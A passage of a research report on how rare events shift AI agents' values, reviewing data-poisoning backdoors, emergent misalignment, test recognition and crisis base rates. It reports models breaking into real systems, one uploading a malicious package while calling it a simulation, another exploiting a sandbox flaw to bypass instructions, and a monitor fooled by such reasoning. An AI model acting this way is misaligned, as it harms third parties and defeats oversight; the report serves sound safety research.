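Some agents learn by updating their weights, and developers may retrain a model on the sessions of many agents at once. Researchers have direct evidence for these systems on whether the number of examples or their share of the training data matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, designed to create a backdoor, a hidden response that in this case made the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain code phrase.

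The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. They still had a similar effect. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model, to comply with harmful requests that included a code phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

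If crises worked like these documents, oversampling wouldn't exaggerate their effect as long as the number of crises was right. But the right number might be far larger than the five expected in one deployment. At one crisis in 2,000 sessions, 250 crises would take about 500,000 sessions, or 50 complete deployments. One support agent would never handle that many, but a company that retrains its model on the combined sessions of 50 agents would have 250 crises in its data, even though their share of the data was no higher. Real crises also vary far more than Souly and colleagues' documents, which all taught the same response, so the number needed to have an effect could be quite different.

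Unexpectedly, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch (a group of examples that the model learns from in one update). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates, so several examples count for less in one update than when spread over several. Packing crises together made their combined effect too large in the washout example, but it could make the effect too small in a system that learns in batches.

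One of the backdoors switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. How fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why.

### How much bad data changes a model broadly

Value change is broader than a backdoor, which is a narrow habit. The closest equivalent to value change in training research is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

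Broad misbehaviour seems to take a much larger share of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different mixtures of good and bad answers. Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active at 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still found no misbehaviour.

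The effects attributed to these percentages may depend on the number of bad examples rather than their share. Every set contained 6,000 examples, so 25% always meant 1,500 bad examples and 75% meant 4,500. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the 1,500 bad examples and vary the amount of good data, as Souly and colleagues did with their poisoned documents. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also fixed the total at 6,000. It is little help on small shares anyway, because it describes the effect of 10% to 25% bad data as insignificant in the results section but dramatic in the conclusion.

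The threshold also depends on how researchers test the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When the same questions told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and only slightly higher, 25.0%, with 90%. Some misalignment appeared in this test with only 5% insecure code.

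Dubiński and colleagues also ran something close to a washout test. They trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. With the Python formatting, which resembled the bad data, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, compared with zero for the original model. *Persona Features* reports a quicker recovery. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, realigned a model on the main test, although some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

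So if researchers test the support agent only on routine refunds, they could conclude that the effect of a crisis has faded when it would return in the next crisis. Researchers need to test agents on both unrelated tasks and situations that resemble the original event. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the closer a test prompt was to the bad training data in the model's internal representation, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

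### Why the two results can both be right

Clean data probably weakens broad misbehaviour much more than it weakens a backdoor. Ordinary text never contains the backdoor's code phrase, so it doesn't teach the model to respond differently to that phrase, and the backdoor can survive any amount of clean data. But every good answer in the training set is an example of how to behave in ordinary situations, so more good answers should weaken broad misbehaviour. Its strength should therefore depend more on the share of bad examples in the training set.

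The Python result fits this explanation fairly well. The helpful conversations taught the model to behave well in conversations, but they included few examples of good behaviour in a coding format, so misalignment persisted there even when a much smaller share of the data was bad. The support agent's 9,995 ordinary sessions might likewise correct a general tendency to overpay but leave in place a bad rule that applies only when a customer is desperate. If so, the number of bad examples would matter more for how the agent behaves in later crises, and their share of the data would matter more for how it behaves the rest of the time. No experiment has tested this on an agent.

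Which events an agent meets may also matter, not just their number or share. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that removing 20% of the bad examples from a training set can lower a model's rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples are removed. Five crises of one sort may therefore change an agent less than two of another, and if a study repeats one scripted crisis five times, that crisis could easily be an unusually harmless or harmful one.

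### The missing thousands of sessions

No published study has followed the effect of a rare event on an agent's values through thousands of ordinary sessions. Das and colleagues stopped at 100 sessions, and the longest runs in *MemoryDojo* last 60. If an effect halves every 500 sessions, as in the earlier washout example, 87% of it would remain after 100. A study of normal size couldn't distinguish this slow decay from a permanent change, even though little of the effect would remain by the next crisis.

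Repeated events separated by long gaps are equally unexplored. Yang and colleagues leave repeated attacks on the same agent to future work. Vaid varied the number of cheats but not the time between them, and calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat leads to lasting misalignment once it enters a shared memory or a training set. No one has studied an agent that writes its own memory by keeping the number of events fixed while varying the number of ordinary sessions around them from hundreds to thousands. Souly and colleagues did this only for training data, where adding a clean document takes far fewer resources than running another session.

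## Do staged events match real ones in kind and in frequency?

Researchers planted nearly all the cheats, instructions and bad training examples in the experiments above. To forecast the support agent's behavior from such results, they need to know whether an agent reacts to a real crisis as it does to a staged one, and how often real crises happen. Models can often tell a test from real use, and the published crisis rates measure different things.

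### Recognising a test

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

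These figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that an agent notices one while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming, 1.2% from tests for reward hacking and 0.018% from real use. The true shares could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

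A support agent that recognises a staged crisis might follow the rulebook and store nothing, because no real customer was in trouble. Researchers would then underestimate the effect of a crisis. Or the agent might store the note "some customers who sound desperate are tests", which would make it more suspicious of real ones, and the study would measure the effect of discovering a test. A paired run doesn't solve this, because only one of the two copies goes through the staged session.

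Memory probably makes tests easier to recognize. The 5.12% figure comes from judging one conversation at a time, whereas the support agent can compare hundreds. If what the agent sees in each laboratory session is 1% more likely in a test than in real use, one session provides almost no evidence. But 300 independent sessions multiply the odds of a test by 1.01^300, or about 20. An agent that keeps only brief notes would lose most of this evidence, but one that stores whole conversations might not.

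### Too weak or too strong

A staged event can affect agents less than a real one would, which can make their response look rarer than it is. In one of Vaid's experiments on cheating, agents copied a cheat that another agent had written in 48 of 84 cases (57%), but copied one that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84 (13%). Perhaps code written by a model looks more like a normal solution to another model. In several other experiments, Vaid planted a real cheater's code, and researchers studying the support agent could similarly use real customers' words.

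Staging can also exaggerate an effect. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation.

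Anthropic then built a simulated version of that exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it believed the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of them, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but decided the people were bots or actors. If an agent does more harm when it thinks nobody can get hurt, a staged event will make the danger look greater than it is.

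Mythos 5 mentioned a simulation even when it was on the real internet, so researchers can't fix this by discarding every run in which the agent does so. The model may also have been using the idea as an excuse. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

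Other details can matter more than realism. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. In replays from one point in that incident, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the site belonged to a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, but a banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. A staged refund dispute could likewise look real and still mislead researchers if it left out the line telling the agent whether it may approve the refund.

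### Triggers taken from real logs

The obvious remedy is to borrow as much as possible from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several attempts to do this. One, called LURE, replays a real record of an agent's work and adds the test request at the end. Another is Dish, the Petri add-on described earlier. Researchers used a third tool, Gram, to test Google's Gemini agents and found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The less realistic tests had apparently caused much of the sabotage.

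To improve a staged scenario, researchers need to know what makes it look staged. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, checks whether the cause is the test environment or the invented tasks by also using the environment to run real tasks that the institute's staff had given to the coding agent Claude Code. If a model suspects a test even when the task is real, the environment needs fixing, but if it suspects only the invented tasks, those need rewriting. For the support agent, researchers could run a few real invoice questions in the laboratory set-up before refining the staged crisis.

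An agent's tools are harder to fake than a customer's words, because their answers depend on files and databases that keep changing. Williams and colleagues worked on this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model played the part of the tools, and another model saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first the simulated ending fooled it only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, once the model playing the tools could consult four things:

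- the original session, including any tool failures in it;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- network services, in read-only form.

Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues, so a simulation in which every tool works perfectly would leave out a class of triggering events.

None of this work has yet produced a realistic year. The comparison covered only the last turn of each session, and in LURE the staged part comes at the end, so nothing follows it. A researcher could start from a support agent's real history, add a crisis that opens with a real customer's first message, and then let the agent continue. But a simulated customer would have to take over after the agent's first reply, and companies have good reason to be careful with records of people in despair.

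### Per user, per conversation, per message

Published rates for possible triggers use at least four different units. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are shares of weekly active users and shares of messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations mentioned at the start, counts conversations. For agents, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes what Anthropic reported about its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives rates per completion, meaning per output the model produces during a task.

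| Event | Rate | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly user | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Message | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly user | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent | 0.05% | Message | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Weekly user | OpenAI |
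| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | Message | OpenAI |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.33% | Conversation | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | Conversation | Sharma and colleagues |
| Agent gets round a restriction | Under 0.01% | Completion | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| Agent transfers data without authorisation | Under 0.0002% | Completion | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |

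The last three rows at least partly describe rare responses. They belong here because an agent that records its own response can turn it into a trigger for later sessions.

Converting a rate per message into a rate per session requires knowing how the messages are spread across sessions. Suppose the support agent's 10,000 sessions contain ten messages each, and 0.05% of the 100,000 messages, or 50, show signs of suicidal thinking. If all 50 come from customers who write about nothing else, they fill five sessions, or one in 2,000, which is the rate used throughout this report. If each comes from a different customer who mentions it once, they appear in 50 sessions, or one in 200. The same published figure can therefore correspond to session rates that differ by a factor of ten.

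Rates per user are no easier to convert. If 10,000 people send 30 messages each in a week, the figures for emotional attachment imply 15 affected users and 90 messages, or six messages per affected user. If they send 100 messages each, the figures imply 20 per affected user. The two suicide figures also measure different events, because the rate per user covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

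Williams and colleagues measured unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's 0.05% is 50 per 100,000 messages. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 7%, but this is not a valid estimate of how often the model mishandles a crisis, because the figures come from different models, five months apart, under different definitions, and the first excludes several kinds of traffic.

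The rate for one use of a product may also be far from the average for the whole product. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. They removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their study can't be used to estimate a base rate for attacks.

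The choice of denominator matters most for agents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, of which 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. The total came to four incidents involving seven runs, which is one run per 1.3 million transcripts examined closely, or one per 69 million searched. For a company that runs agents with internet access on hard security tasks, the smallest denominator is probably the most relevant, and using the largest makes the problem look almost 3,000 times rarer.

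Classifiers make mistakes even when the rate uses the right unit. Suppose one catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags one ordinary session in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the measured rate will be about one in 690, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flagged sessions will be ordinary. Chance variation is a smaller problem for a company with good logs. If 100,000 sessions contained 50 crises, the 95% confidence interval for the count would be roughly 37 to 66.

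### A tenfold error

Without a company's own logs, an estimate of how often crises occur could well be off by a factor of ten. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) forecast rates of misbehaviour from the same public conversations of 2023 and 2024 that Williams and colleagues used. Of their predictions, 95% were off by a factor of about 11 or less. Errors were on average about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the rest. The study predicted rates of bad replies rather than crises, but estimates of crises from old public data would face the same difficulty, since people now use AI differently.

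How much such an error matters for the support agent depends on whether the effects of repeated crises accumulate. The third column of the table below uses the invented rates from earlier, in which the share of agents whose values change levels off at 14% after a few crises. The fourth column assumes that every crisis changes the values of 8% of the agents that haven't yet changed. Both columns start at 2% with no crisis.

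| True crisis rate | Crises expected in 10,000 sessions | Value change if later crises add little | Value change if every crisis carries the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 13.7% | 34% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 14.0% | 98% |

If later crises add little risk, a researcher who assumes one crisis in 2,000 sessions will forecast that 13.7% of agents will change. That forecast will be almost exactly right if the true rate is one in 200, but about two and a half times too high if it is one in 20,000. If every crisis carries the same risk, a researcher who underestimates the rate tenfold will forecast that a third of agents will change when nearly all of them will. For very rare events, the two columns agree, and a tenfold error in the base rate produces a nearly tenfold error in the added risk.

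Base rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system during those weeks may partly explain this. It therefore makes sense to forecast for a range of base rates, as in the table, and to use recent logs.

### Events nobody has listed

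Everything so far assumes that researchers know which events to count. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Neither feature is unusual, but nobody had listed the combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten ordinary complications, such as a broken tool or an impossible task, can already form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

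There is a simple way to estimate how much a list leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, says that the chance that the next event belongs to a type not yet seen is approximately

number of types seen exactly once / total number of events seen.

Suppose a company has logged 500 unusual events and sorted them into types, and 40 of the events are the only one of their type. Then an estimated 40/500, or about 8%, of future unusual events will be of a type that isn't in the log. The estimate comes from setting aside each logged event in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 499, which it doesn't for those 40.

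If those 500 events came from 100,000 sessions, the support agent will encounter about 50 unusual events during its deployment, including about four of unlisted types. The chance of at least one unlisted event is 98%, compared with 11% in a 300-session run. By this estimate, unlisted events are almost as common as customers in crisis.

The result depends on how finely the company sorts its events. If "threatens to sue" is one type, few types will be seen only once, but if "threatens to sue over a late sofa" is a separate type, many will be. Two events should share a type if they would plausibly have the same effect on the agent. The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it will be too low if attackers keep inventing new methods. It also ignores how much damage events do, so the unlisted 8% could be harmless or could include an event that ruins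 the agent.

An audit that checks for each new problem separately can miss how common the problems are in total. A hundred new types of misbehaviour, each in 0.001% of replies, would all fall below the 0.003% threshold of the audit by Williams and colleagues, but together they would affect one reply in 1,000.

Reweighting can't restore an event that the study never produces, and someone has to think of an event before inserting it. Having a model write the scenarios makes the list longer, but the model draws on information it already has about how agents fail. Nothing in Anthropic's audits before release indicated misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. Anthropic has since added the scenario to its tests.

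### What long real deployments add

Real use produces triggering events that nobody has to imagine first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then made the submission. Earlier models in the same position had given up, so the conflicting instructions became a trigger only with a more persistent model.

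After several such failures, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use, which is some evidence that test results carry over when the triggers come from real incidents. When OpenAI replayed the original situations to check its new safeguards, the model didn't always misbehave in the same way, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. So, as with other paired runs, one replay of a real crisis wouldn't be enough to check a safeguard.

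Finding unlisted events takes many sessions, but not necessarily long deployments. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a company needs about 300,000 sessions. These could come from 1,000 agents with 300 sessions each or 30 agents with 10,000 each. The 30 long deployments are much more useful for studying value change, because researchers can see how the event affects an agent with a long memory and can often follow that agent for thousands of ordinary sessions afterwards. However, there is no matching copy of the agent that didn't experience the event, so a researcher who wants to know what the event caused still has to reproduce it in a paired laboratory run.

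Somebody also has to notice the event. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. That monitor was checking for break-ins and sabotage. A support agent that has become slightly too generous with refunds is less conspicuous, and its company would probably find out only by giving it the same refund test every few hundred sessions and comparing the answers.
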